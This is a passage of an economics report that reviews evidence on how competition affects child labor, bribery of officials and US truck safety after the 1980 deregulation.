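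Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005), in *The Effect of Trade Liberalization on Child Labor*, studied Vietnam in the 1990s, when the government relaxed its limits on rice exports. The price of rice rose by about 30% relative to other consumer prices, but by more in some places than in others. They followed the same rural households over time and compared places with larger and smaller price rises. Child labor fell more where the price rose more, and the price increase accounted for almost half of the national decline in those years. A higher price could also have drawn more children into the fields by making their work more valuable, but most rural households grew rice, and the extra income meant that many could afford to keep their children out of work.

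Shleifer's argument concerns falling prices, so India's tariff cuts of the 1990s are a closer match than Vietnam, where trade raised the price producers received. After 1991 India reduced its average tariff from over 80% to below 40%, exposing local industries to foreign competition. In *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments* (2010), Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova compared districts by how many of their workers had been in industries that lost protection. Child labor fell and schooling rose across rural India during the decade, but both improved less in the districts most exposed to the cuts. Poverty also fell less in those districts, and the cost of schooling seems to have been an important reason poorer families kept children at home or at work.

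The Indian result supports part of Shleifer's account, since stronger competition slowed the decline in child labor. But it did so by lowering some parents' incomes, and the study does not show factory owners replacing adults with children to match a rival's price. Because the study compares districts with one another, it also cannot show whether the tariff cuts raised or lowered child labor in India as a whole.

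In *International Trade and Child Labor* (2006), Edmonds and Pavcnik estimated that a country 10% more open to trade has about 7% less child labor. This could be because richer countries trade more, so Edmonds and Pavcnik used geography to isolate differences in trade that income does not cause, and also adjusted for income. The remaining relationship was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. National averages could still miss factories that hire children to win export orders, but they do not support the idea that trade generally increases child labor.

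### When bans backfire

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 banned the employment of children under 14 in listed occupations and industrial processes. It did not cover most farm work, and it exempted workshops where families worked with their own children. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) used employment surveys from before and after the Act to compare children below the age limit with older children. After the ban, children's wages fell relative to adults' and more children worked. School enrollment also fell, and affected households became worse off on several measures, including spending and calorie intake.

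One explanation of how a ban can increase child labor builds on Basu and Van's model. Under a weakly enforced ban, employers still hire children but pay them less because they risk a fine. This reduces the income of the poorest families, who may then send more children to work. Suppose a family needs 10 a day, the parent earns 7 and one child earns 3. If the risk of a fine reduces the child's wage to 2, the family is short by 1, and the parents may send a second child to work.

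The study's method assumes that, without the ban, employment among younger and older children would have changed in similar ways. If something else affected the younger group in those years, such as a change in primary schooling, part of the result may not be due to the ban. Wages fell as work rose, which makes the study's explanation more plausible, since a simple increase in demand for child workers would have raised their pay.

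A ban is most likely to work if inspectors can make hiring children unprofitable and the law covers the small workshops and farms where children might otherwise find work. Families also need another source of income, from higher adult wages or public support. The Staffordshire potteries met some of these conditions because they were concentrated in one district, already had inspectors nearby under the older Factory Acts, and could replace much of the children's work with machinery.

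### Competition between American states

A state that bans child labor may lose factories to a neighbor that allows it, so governments face the same problem as the pottery owners. In the United States, manufacturers in states with strict laws competed with Southern cotton mills that could hire younger children. Congress tried to impose a common rule with the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. The Act barred interstate trade in goods from factories that had recently employed children under 14, or 14- and 15-year-olds at night, for more than eight hours a day, or for more than six days a week.

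Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in North Carolina, sued to block the law. North Carolina allowed children to work in factories from the age of 12. The federal government argued that states with weak laws had an unfair advantage over states with strict ones. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that Congress had no power to make states use their own authority to prevent "possible unfair competition". In his dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that Congress could regulate goods once they crossed state lines, whatever the indirect effect on the states.

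The Act had been in force for only nine months. Congress then taxed companies that employed children, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress next proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. There was no lasting national rule until the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which the Court upheld in *United States v. Darby* (1941), overruling *Hammer*.

Child labor fell steeply even without that rule. According to census figures, about 18% of American children aged 10 to 15 had jobs in 1910 and about 5% in 1930. State laws became stricter over the period, but competition between states evidently did not prevent the decline. It is also unclear how much the laws contributed. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling, 1999) compared children just above and below the legal working age between 1880 and 1910, in states with and without age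 limits, and found that the limits had little effect. Rising family incomes and new machinery may have mattered more.

### Child labor today

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNICEF estimate that 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work. UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) puts the total in 2000 at 246 million, so it fell by 44% while world trade grew rapidly. The estimates come from national surveys representing 60% of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Summary child labour global estimates 2024 trends and road forward*.

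Agriculture accounts for 61% of child labor, services for 27%, and industry, including mining and manufacturing, for 13%, so a factory that hires children to undercut another factory is not typical. Many child laborers work on family farms or sell goods in markets, although a family farm may also sell its crops in a highly competitive market.

The regional figures also suggest that poverty and weak public services contribute more to child labor than exposure to trade does. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 87 million child laborers, nearly two-thirds of the world total. In Asia and the Pacific, which has many of the world's export factories, the number fell from 49 million to 28 million between 2020 and 2024. The world still missed its target of ending child labor by 2025, and UNICEF calculates that ending it within five years would require progress 11 times faster.

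Rich countries still have child labor violations. In fiscal year 2024, the US Department of Labor found 4,030 children working illegally in 736 cases and imposed $15.1 million in penalties, or about $3,700 per child. It found 30% fewer children than the year before but imposed 89% more in penalties. In November 2023, the department began calculating fines per violation instead of per child. These figures cover only the violations that inspectors find, so they cannot show whether child labor is rising or falling.

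Investigators found at least 102 children, some as young as 13, working for Packers Sanitation Services, a contractor that cleaned slaughterhouses at night. The children worked at 13 plants in eight states. In 2023 the company paid about $1.5 million in penalties, or $15,138 per child, which was then the legal maximum.

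## Bribery when rivals also pay

An importer who bribes a customs officer to skip a tariff has lower costs than a rival who pays it in full, but an importer who has to bribe the officer for a stamp they are legally entitled to has higher costs. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny distinguished these two cases in their 1993 article *Corruption* and expected competition to spread only the first kind of bribe.

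### Two kinds of bribe

Cost-reducing bribery lowers what a firm pays the state. Shleifer and Vishny call it corruption with theft, because the official lets the firm keep money it owes the treasury. In cost-raising bribery, or corruption without theft, the firm pays a bribe on top of the official price for something it is entitled to.

Suppose a product costs 100 abroad and the official tariff is 20.

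| | Importer's total cost | State receives | Official receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Bribe of 8 instead of the tariff | 108 | 0 | 8 |
| Bribe of 8 on top of the tariff | 128 | 20 | 8 |

Importers who avoid the tariff can sell at 112 and still earn 4 a unit. An honest importer loses 8 a unit at that price and must copy them or close, so the pressure comes through the survival channel. If the price falls only to 122, the honest importer still earns 2 a unit, and the pressure comes through the income channel.

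When the bribe comes on top of the tariff, the incentives reverse. An importer who avoids the bribe has costs of 120 and can undercut rivals who pay it and have costs of 128.

The incentives to report also differ. The importer who replaced the tariff with a bribe saved 12 and the official gained 8, so both would lose by reporting it, and both could face prosecution. An honest competitor has a motive to complain but usually no proof. The importer who paid 8 on top of the tariff gained nothing and has a strong reason to report the official. For these reasons, Shleifer and Vishny thought cost-reducing bribery was harder to detect and more likely to spread.

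Their prediction about cost-raising bribery depends on firms being able to refuse to pay. Suppose the official leaves a shipment on the dock when the importer refuses, and the delay costs the importer 15 in spoiled stock and lost orders. Refusing now costs 135 in total and paying costs 128, so importers pay. Competition may make refusal harder, since customers will not wait for late goods if a rival can deliver on time.

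Bribes for government contracts fit neither category neatly. They bring in revenue instead of lowering costs, and only one firm can win each contract.

### What firms report

*Corruption and Product Market Competition* (Alexeev and Song, 2010) tested the prediction with World Bank surveys of manufacturers in 33 countries, mostly from 2002 to 2005. Managers estimated what share of annual sales a firm like theirs paid officials to "get things done" with customs, taxes, licenses, regulations and services. The average estimate was 1.5%. The paper compared firms in the same country, year and broad industry, and adjusted for ownership, size, age, exports and location.

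Simple comparisons gave mixed results. Firms whose customers would leave after a price rise paid more in bribes, as the theory predicts. But firms with large market shares also paid more, the opposite of what it predicts, and the number of competitors made no clear difference.

These comparisons may mislead because bribery can itself change how much competition a firm faces, for example if officials sell protection from new entrants. To address this, Alexeev and Song used instrumental variables, the method that Habte and Holm applied to Swedish vehicle inspections. Their instruments were a firm's machinery per worker and the share of its capacity in use. Expensive machinery keeps new firms out of an industry, and firms with idle capacity compete harder for orders. The method assumes that both instruments affect bribery only through competition.

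With this adjustment, firms with more competitors, smaller market shares or thinner markups paid more in bribes. Firms with 10% more competitors paid a little over 5% more as a share of sales, for example about 1.6% instead of 1.5%. These results are not very robust. When Alexeev and Song replaced each firm's own machinery figure with the figure for the same industry in the United States, the effects of competitor numbers and market share were no longer statistically significant. They also concede that their estimate for markups is implausibly large.

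It is also unclear which kind of bribe the managers had in mind. Alexeev and Song take the answers to refer mostly to cost-reducing bribery. But the question was about payments that firms are "sometimes required to make", so a manager who had to pay for a routine permit would have included that too.

In *The effect of market competition on bribery in emerging economies*, Malesky, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a similar question but interpreted many of the answers in the opposite way. Their data came from an annual survey of about 10,000 Vietnamese firms between 2006 and 2017. They wanted to separate firms that pay for an advantage from firms that pay because everyone does. They classified a market as open if other firms in the same industry and province had taken 30 days or less on average to register, and as closed otherwise. They measured how customary bribery was by the share of those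 other firms that called informal payments common.

Firms in both kinds of market paid more in bribes where bribery was common, but the difference was about twice as large in open markets. Where bribery was most common, firms paid about 5.5% of revenue in open markets and 3.8% in closed ones. Where it was uncommon, they paid less in open markets than in closed ones, about 1.0% compared with 1.5%.

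A new provincial leader made policy less predictable and gave firms more to gain from influence. When a province changed leaders, bribes in closed markets rose from 2.86% to 3.06% of revenue, but bribes in open markets did not change significantly. Malesky and colleagues conclude that firms in closed markets bribe to obtain profitable privileges, while firms in open markets mostly pay customary charges for services they are entitled to.

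This is a problem for Shleifer and Vishny's argument, because it links open competition to cost-raising bribery. One explanation, as in the example of the goods on the dock, is that more firms make a longer queue, which strengthens the official's position. However, the survey recorded only each firm's total bribes, so the type of bribe has to be inferred from the type of market. Officials may also have slowed registration on purpose to collect bribes, in which case corruption is part of the reason some markets are closed.

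### Whether refusing costs a firm its growth

If bribery spreads because honest firms fall behind, firms that pay no bribes should grow more slowly than those that do. Fisman, Guriev and colleagues tested this in *Corruption and Firm Growth* (2022), using surveys of almost 88,000 firms in 141 economies from 2006 to 2020. They compared firms in the same industry, region and year.

Sales grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly at firms that paid no bribes than at firms that paid some. The whole difference came from countries with more corruption, where the gap was about 3 points. In less corrupt countries, firms that paid no bribes grew as fast as the rest. Among firms that paid, those that paid more grew more slowly, and once bribes reached around 10% of sales, these firms had no advantage over firms that paid nothing.

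Refusing to pay bribes therefore seems to hurt a firm only where many others pay, but competition from cheaper rivals may not be the reason. The growth gap did not vary with the number of competitors a firm reported, and Fisman and colleagues suggest instead that corrupt officials deny permits and licenses to firms that will not pay. Growing firms may also need more permits and so deal with more officials who ask for bribes. The researchers do not claim that bribery causes growth.

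In their data, firms with more competitors were more likely to report paying bribes, but they did not pay a larger share of sales. In the 37 countries with three rounds of surveys, the share of firms that reported paying bribes fell by half.

Gauthier, Goyette and Kouamé (2020), in *Why Do Firms Pay Bribes?*, looked at who starts the transaction. They divided 18,005 firms in 75 developing countries into four groups, based on surveys from 2002 to 2006:

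| | Share of firms | Sales hidden from the tax authorities | Share of contract value paid in bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid after a request | 24% | 24% | 5.1% |
| Paid without a request | 17% | 29% | 5.2% |
| Refused a request | 9% | 14% | 1.3% |
| No request and no payment | 50% | 18% | 0.6% |

About one in four firms asked for a bribe refused to pay. Firms that complained more about competition from informal businesses were more likely to pay when asked.

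Gauthier, Goyette and Kouamé then used instrumental variables to estimate the effects of each kind of bribe. Paying a requested bribe increased the share of sales hidden from the tax authorities by about 16 percentage points, while volunteering one had no significant effect. They suggest that offering a tax inspector money reveals that a firm has something to hide. For government contracts, firms that volunteered bribes paid about 16 or 17 percentage points more of the contract's value, compared with about 4 points more for firms that paid on request.

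The tax result shows that a firm can be better off paying a bribe an inspector demands than paying its taxes. But the contrast between requested and volunteered bribes depends heavily on the statistical method. In the simple averages, the firms that volunteered bribes hid the most sales, and the two groups of payers spent almost the same on contracts. Gauthier and colleagues based their instruments on the behavior of similar firms nearby, which may share other habits that affect tax evasion.

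### Evidence that competition reduces bribery

It is equally plausible that competition reduces corruption. An official can take only what a firm can pay. A firm that earns 30 a unit in rent can hand over up to 30 and survive, but one that earns 3 will close or move if the official asks for 5. By removing rent, competition leaves less for officials to take. Rent therefore attracts extortion, in addition to giving owners money to spend on ethical conduct or a reason to misbehave, as section 1 described.

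Alberto Ades and Rafael Di Tella found support for this argument in 1999. Their study, as Alexeev and Song describe it, compared countries by how much they imported, how much they depended on fuel and mineral exports, and how far they were from the world's major exporters. In surveys, countries more exposed to foreign competition were seen as less corrupt. Patrick Emerson found a similar pattern in 2006 using international rankings of competitiveness and economic freedom.

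Tax inspectors in Kyrgyzstan also appear to look for firms with excess profits. In a randomized experiment by Francesco Amodio and colleagues, which Fisman and colleagues summarize, some inspectors could earn rewards for good anonymous ratings from the firms they visited. Corruption fell, and the inspectors turned their attention toward firms with fewer competitors, larger market shares and higher profits. Random assignment makes this better evidence about officials' behavior than a comparison of countries, but the experiment does not test what happens when a market becomes more competitive.

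Reverse causation may explain part of the disagreement. Corrupt officials can restrict licenses and then sell them, which leaves fewer firms in the market. Countries with little competition will then have more corruption even if competition does nothing to prevent it. Ades and Di Tella tried to correct for this by using countries' population and land area to predict their imports. Alexeev and Song doubt that this works, since size could be related to corruption in other ways. Corruption can also increase competition if a bribe lets small firms enter a market without meeting expensive regulations.

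The effect of competition on bribery probably also depends on the type of bribe. Competition leaves firms with less excess profit for officials to extort, but it gives more firms a reason to bribe officials for lower taxes or tariffs. A national corruption index combines the two effects, so where most bribes are for scarce licenses or mining rights, less competition will go with more corruption. Both effects together could explain the finding that firms with more competitors pay bribes more often but do not pay larger amounts.

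None of these studies documents an honest importer losing customers to a rival that pays less in tariffs. The prediction about cost-reducing bribery remains plausible, and the survey evidence slightly favors it.

### When the law binds only some rivals

Anti-bribery laws provide a more direct test because they raise the risk of bribery for some firms but not for their competitors. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. American companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes. Congress responded in 1988 by requiring the government to negotiate similar rules with other countries, which led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, drawn up through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 46 countries in the convention have agreed to prosecute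 firms that bribe officials abroad.

Britain went further with the Bribery Act 2010, which allows unlimited fines and requires companies to set up internal controls. Stefan Zeume studied how investors reacted when the government published the draft on March 25, 2009, and summarized his results for the Cato Institute. He compared about 1,100 British companies with 9,500 others. The 20% of British companies most exposed to corrupt countries each lost at least $10 million in market value. Direct competitors outside the Act's reach gained about 0.5% relative to comparable firms, and those headquartered outside the OECD gained almost twice as much.

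British companies' later results were consistent with the market's reaction. Their revenue outside the OECD grew 12 to 15 percentage points more slowly than foreign companies' revenue, and they opened fewer subsidiaries there.

Part of the loss could reflect the cost of the new controls, which honest companies also had to pay. Zeume points out that foreign companies with British subsidiaries also lost value, although the Act did not require them to introduce the controls. That makes bribery a more likely explanation, but an honest company might also avoid corrupt countries for fear that one employee's bribe would lead to an unlimited fine. The study measures investors' expectations and changes in sales, not bribes themselves.

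In a 2018 study, Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky measured bribery by foreign firms in Vietnam. They asked managers how many activities on a list their firm had engaged in, without asking which ones. Only some managers' lists included bribery, so the difference between the two groups' average answers shows how common it was. In 2010 the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention entered its third phase, in which members review how well each country enforces the law. Firms from member countries then bribed less. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) report in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* that bribery by firms from other countries rose just as sharply.

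In a follow-up study, Chapman and colleagues argued that the unbound firms were responding to a new opportunity. A firm has more to gain from a bribe when its strongest competitors have stopped paying, because it is more likely to win. They also found that firms from countries that enforced the convention were more likely to bribe through Vietnamese subcontractors, so part of the apparent improvement came from hiding bribes.

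Crippa and colleagues tested whether the same thing happened worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. Counting all of them would make countries with active prosecutors look the most corrupt, so they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the firm's home country. They compared firms whose home countries had entered the third phase with firms whose countries had not, before and after the change. They also used trade data to estimate how much the two groups competed in the same foreign markets.

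Recorded bribery by the bound firms fell by an amount roughly equal to its earlier average where the two groups competed little. Where they competed more, unbound firms bribed more often, and at the highest levels of competition they added nearly twice as many cases as the bound firms had given up. The researchers call this leakage, by analogy with climate policies that move emissions abroad.

Bribery among bound firms probably did not disappear as completely as the data suggest. The data include only discovered cases, and firms that face greater penalties have more reason to hide their bribes. The increase among unbound firms is more likely to be real, because nothing in the convention made their bribes easier to detect. It also fits the earlier finding from Vietnam.

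This is the closest that research on bribery comes to isolating the effect of competition. Shleifer describes firms that bribe because their rivals do, but here firms bribed more after their rivals had stopped, probably because many of these bribes were for contracts and licenses that only a few firms could win. In both cases, a rule that covers only some competitors moves business toward the others.

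A government that prosecutes its own exporters for bribery puts them at a disadvantage, just as an American state did to its businesses when it banned child labor before its neighbors. Governments therefore have a reason to sign the convention but enforce it weakly. Peer reviews are meant to counter this, and enforcement increased after their third phase began. Crippa and colleagues count 259 cases enforced by members from 2005 to 2009 and 641 over the next five years.

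### The American pause of 2025

On February 10, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. For 180 days, the department could not open new investigations under the Act unless the Attorney General made an exception, and it had to review existing cases. According to the order, American enforcement was excessive and harmed the country's economic competitiveness by punishing companies for practices that are routine elsewhere.

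On June 9, 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued new guidelines that let enforcement resume with narrower priorities. Prosecutors were to focus on bribery that involved drug cartels and similar organizations, threatened national security, or deprived identifiable American companies of fair competition. They were not to pursue routine business courtesies.

Zeume's results support the claim that strict rules cost the companies they bind. But the United States also restrains those companies' foreign rivals. American authorities started 231 of the 351 cases in Crippa and colleagues' data that first came to light outside both the firm's home country and the country where it paid the bribe. A general pause in enforcement therefore also reduces the risk for foreign companies that bribe to beat American ones. The June guidelines partly address this by keeping such cases a priority.

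The announcement itself may affect conduct. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran a bribery game with 2,506 participants in nine countries. Some participants played with a monitor, who could pay to report a bribe, which gave the briber a 50% chance of being fined. Participants offered far fewer bribes when there was a monitor, and the difference depended on how likely they thought a report was. They were often wrong about this, expecting Germans to report most often when in fact Americans did. If deterrence depends this much on what people expect, a publicly announced pause could weaken it even if prosecutors continue with serious cases.

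An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges under the Act, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could still face prosecution under the next administration.

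## Truck safety in the United States after deregulation in 1980

Trucking is a good industry for studying whether competition affects safety, because federal agencies collect data on every fatal road crash in the United States. In 1980 Congress made it easier for new firms to enter the industry and for carriers to cut prices, and the number of licensed carriers doubled within six years. Many observers feared that trucks would become more dangerous.

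### What the Motor Carrier Act changed

Before 1980 the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, restricted entry to the trucking industry, and trucking companies set prices jointly through associations called rate bureaus. In *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, Alexander writes that the bureaus acted as cartels and that the companies shared the resulting excess profits with unionized workers.

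The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it much easier for new firms to start and for existing firms to enter or leave markets, and it gave carriers more freedom to set prices. The number of truckers with federal operating authority rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986. Traynor and McCarthy (1993), in *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry*, report that research on the change found lower prices, wages and rents, with no significant effect on service quality. In 1994 Congress extended deregulation to trucking within states.

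The 1980 deregulation was economic, removing government control over prices and entry into the industry. Federal truck safety rules, which dated from 1940, stayed in force.

Most people killed in truck crashes neither work for the carrier nor buy its services. Savage (1999), in *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety*, counted an average of 4,911 people killed a year in trucking from 1990 to 1995, of whom 645 were employees. Nearly all the others were pedestrians or people in other vehicles.

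### Why economists expected more crashes

Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, described four ways in which deregulation might reduce safety. They appear in Savage (2003), *Deregulation and Safety*:

- Some new firms would openly offer a cheaper, less safe service to customers who preferred the lower price.
- Others would charge as much as a careful carrier while saving on safety, then leave the industry before their customers found out.
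- Inexperienced owners would underestimate the cost of crashes, because they pay for equipment and training immediately while crashes happen at random over many years.
- Established firms close to bankruptcy would cut maintenance and training, knowing that bankruptcy would protect them from claims after a major crash.

Carriers that openly charge low prices fit Shleifer's argument best, because they push down the price that careful rivals can charge, while a dishonest carrier that charges full price does not. Fines are least likely to deter firms close to bankruptcy, as section 1 explained.

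Nobody knows exactly how much a carrier can save by neglecting safety. The only relevant estimate Savage found was that high-quality trucking firms had costs 6% to 7% higher than those of lower-quality firms. The study behind that estimate measured quality by customers' opinions of matters other than safety, so it is a rough guide at best.

Alexander doubted that owners would cut safety spending, because their future profits depend on safe and timely deliveries. He also suggested that lower wages might lead firms to spend more on safety. Drivers accept a dangerous job only if something compensates them for the risk, so a firm that pays less may have to provide better equipment or training.

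### What happened to crashes

Some of the predicted problems did appear. Savage cites research published in 1989 by Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara, in which new trucking firms had worse crash records than established ones. Price competition drove many medium-sized carriers out of the industry. Savage also reports in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety* that, in federal records covering 75,000 carriers, the smallest firms had about twice the crash rate of the largest.

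But trucking as a whole became safer. According to Savage, the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed roughly constant in the two decades after the Act while truck miles doubled, so fatal crashes per mile fell by about half.

Workplace injuries did not rise either. Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared trucking with manufacturing from 1973 to 2001 and found no sign that deregulation had affected injury rates. Fewer than one in nine of the injuries and illnesses came from crashes, so the comparison mostly concerns other hazards, such as lifting. The data also leave out self-employed drivers, who may face the strongest pressure to work unsafely.

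The number of crashes a carrier has depends on more than its safety spending. In *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, Traynor and McCarthy (1991) also included in their model restrictions on the routes a carrier could serve and the total miles it drove. Suppose a carrier that has 100 crashes a year spends less on brakes, which raises its crashes per mile by 5%. If it can also take more direct routes and drive 10% fewer miles, its crashes fall to about 95 (100 × 1.05 × 0.9). If lower prices then bring in enough freight to increase its mileage by 20%, its crashes rise to about 113.

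These effects oppose each other, so the overall result has to be measured. Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model with accident records and found that deregulation had not made the roads less safe and might have made them safer. An earlier study by Traynor found that deregulation had lowered accident rates in California.

However, firms under financial pressure tended to have more accidents. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the highest accident rates among the financially weakest carriers. The Department of Transportation rejected its findings. Poor management could also explain the pattern, since a badly run firm may both lose money and have more crashes.

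A Virginia Tech thesis, *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* (1992), tested whether the link between carriers' poor finances and their preventable accidents became stronger after deregulation. It compared data from 1975–76 and 1985–86. The link strengthened at unionized firms and among owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, but weakened at nonunion firms. The thesis had predicted instead that union contracts would limit dangerous cost-cutting. The results only partly support the idea that competition made poor finances more dangerous.

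### Stricter safety laws

The crash record is hard to interpret mainly because Congress tightened safety law soon after it deregulated the industry. Laws passed in 1982, 1984 and 1986 raised vehicle standards and funded more safety audits and roadside inspections. They also created uniform tests for a national commercial driver's license and barred drivers from holding licenses in multiple states. Some drivers had used their extra licenses to keep driving after one state revoked theirs. The 1982 law also protected drivers who refused to operate unsafe vehicles.

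The fatal crash rate fell for all vehicles in the same period, as cars protected their occupants better, more people wore seat belts, fewer drove drunk, and emergency medical care improved. The rate fell faster for large trucks. Savage dates this faster decline to the mid-1980s, which suggests that the new safety laws contributed.

The crash record therefore shows that trucking could become both more competitive and safer when the government strengthened its safety rules, but not what would have happened if Congress had passed only the 1980 Act. Savage thinks limits on entry had worked as an unofficial safety control that formal rules had to replace. He found that governments also had to increase enforcement for railroads and airlines, because inspectors were dealing with inexperienced new firms, bankruptcies and constant turnover.

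Some kinds of enforcement worked much better than others. The government audited carriers' safety management and, as a result, took action against or advised about 2,000 firms a year. Savage and his colleague Leon Moses estimated that these firms then reduced their crash rates by 43%, and that the benefits were more than four times the costs. Part of the improvement could have happened anyway if auditors tended to visit firms after an unusually bad year.

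Roadside inspections cost more than they were worth under realistic assumptions, mainly because they delayed trucks. Savage recommended shorter inspections in less predictable places, with more attention to the driver's condition. But he thought this would be worthwhile only if the penalties for driving too many hours became much more severe. His proposal would raise both the chance of detection and the penalty in the formula from section 1.

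### Lower pay and longer hours for drivers

Michael Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, argues that competition made trucking less safe by reducing drivers' pay. In the mid-twentieth century, truck driving was among the best-paid manual jobs in the United States. In *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, Ryley and Belzer (2024) attribute the later decline in pay and conditions to deregulation and weaker unions. The median long-haul employee earned $50,000 in 2012 dollars and worked 62 hours a week.

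Most truck drivers have no legal right to overtime pay. The median driver earned about $16.96 an hour in 2018 dollars. A worker who received time and a half after 40 hours could earn the same amount for the same weekly hours with a base wage of $14.40.

Most long-distance trucking companies pay by the mile or by the load, so drivers often earn nothing while they wait at a warehouse. Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002), in *Paying for Safety*, found an average of 3.6 unpaid hours on a trip of 906 miles. Federal rules allow up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day and also limit total working hours over a week. A driver who records the wait as time off uses less of the weekly limit, leaving more hours for paid driving later in the week.

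In a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers, about three-quarters admitted they regularly broke the limits on hours. Nearly one in five said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous month. Drivers paid more per mile were less likely to report breaking the limits.

Ryley and Belzer cite research suggesting that much of the pay premium drivers earned before deregulation was for skill and experience. If so, cutting pay would drive away some of the safest drivers. Lower pay need not make the roads more dangerous if it only removes rent, meaning pay above what it takes to keep drivers in the job, because the same drivers might stay for less.

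But higher pay does not always lead to shorter hours. Belzer and colleagues used a survey of drivers to estimate how weekly hours varied with pay:

| Pay per mile | Estimated hours per week |
|---|---|
| 20.0 cents | 48.9 |
| 25.0 cents | 60.1 |
| 31.4 cents | 65.1 |
| 37.8 cents | 59.9 |
| 42.1 cents | 50.6 |

Up to a rate of 31.4 cents, a raise makes each extra hour more rewarding, so drivers work more. Above that rate, they can afford to turn down work, and their hours fall. The average driver in the survey earned 29.5 cents, so by these estimates a small raise would have lengthened the working week.

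### The J.B. Hunt pay raise

The best-known evidence on pay and safety comes from J.B. Hunt, a very large trucking company that raised wages in February 1997 to reduce crashes and turnover. Belzer and colleagues obtained records for 11,540 drivers over two 13-month periods, one before the raise and one after. The data covered 92,528 person-months (a person-month is one driver observed for one month).

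| | Before the raise | After the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| Unmarried | 53.6% | 43.7% |
| Average base pay per mile | 26.2 cents | 33.6 cents |
| Miles driven per month | 9,155 | 9,190 |

The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) reports an estimate that drivers whose base pay was 10% higher had a 34% lower risk of a crash. A 10% raise during the observation period was associated with a 6% lower risk. Overall, crashes were about 50% lower after the raise, according to the report.

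Since monthly mileage hardly changed, the improvement did not come from less driving. The company had usually hired inexperienced drivers and trained them, but after the raise it attracted experienced ones and screened applicants more carefully. It also aimed to keep only its safest existing drivers and promised to send drivers home within two weeks of a request. Any of these changes could have reduced crashes, and the main analysis could not adjust for the experience of everyone who already worked there.

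In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, a later analysis of the same raise, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006) dealt with part of this problem by adjusting for drivers' experience before and after they joined the company. Crashes still fell among the drivers who stayed. This makes it more likely that the raise itself improved safety, although the company's other changes may have helped.

When a policy covers the whole industry, it matters whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or makes existing drivers more careful, although Belzer and colleagues suggest that the distinction may not matter for public policy. If one company raises pay and hires the safest drivers away from its rivals, some of the crashes it avoids may happen at those rivals instead. An industry-wide raise would improve safety through recruitment only if it brought safer drivers into trucking or kept them from leaving.

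J.B. Hunt raised pay in a competitive market, so competition does not always prevent a firm from spending more on safety. Fewer crashes and lower turnover can offset part of that expense. But a carrier does not bear the full cost of its crashes. Ryley and Belzer put the average cost of a fatal truck crash at over $5.6 million in 2023 dollars, far above the minimum insurance that carriers must hold.

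### Pay and safety across the industry

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in their 2024 report that the evidence is "insufficient to determine" whether pay methods and working conditions affect safety in long-distance trucking. Almost all carriers that move full truckloads over long distances pay by the mile or load and have similar working conditions, so researchers have little to compare. Companies that pay by the hour tend to offer regular routes and more nights at home, which could themselves make driving safer. No study has randomly assigned truck drivers to different pay methods.

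Competition may explain why carriers use similar pay and scheduling methods. According to the National Academies, a carrier that departs too far from the usual methods will find it harder to compete. This resembles the survival channel, though the effect of these working conditions on crashes remains uncertain.

In comparisons between carriers, those that pay drivers more generally have fewer crashes. In a sample of more than 100 companies, Belzer and colleagues found 9.2% fewer crashes for every 10% increase in total compensation. Ryley and Belzer found fewer crashes at carriers in counties where truckers earned more relative to local households. The National Academies point out that well-managed companies may both pay more and have fewer crashes, so such comparisons can exaggerate the effect of pay.

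In 2026 Walter Ryley, Kevin Conner and Belzer published a study of more than 40,000 carriers, using safety records and regional earnings. The link between higher pay and fewer crashes weakened when jobs were scarce or carriers faced greater cost pressure, according to Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*. Competition might make carriers less safe if cost pressure leads them to cut maintenance or tighten schedules, which would offset some of the benefit of better-paid drivers. The link could also weaken without carriers becoming less safe, because good drivers may accept low wages when jobs are scarce, making pay a weaker sign of driver quality.

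Some governments have tried to set a common rule for pay. In 2012 Australia created a tribunal to ensure that road transport pay supported safety, but a new government abolished it in 2016. Ryley and Belzer cite research reporting more insolvencies and more deaths in truck collisions afterward, though the timing alone does not show that abolition caused them. South Korea introduced minimum rates under a 2018 law that covered only about 6% of its commercial freight vehicles, and the rates expired at the end of 2022.

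### Electronic logs and recent crash figures

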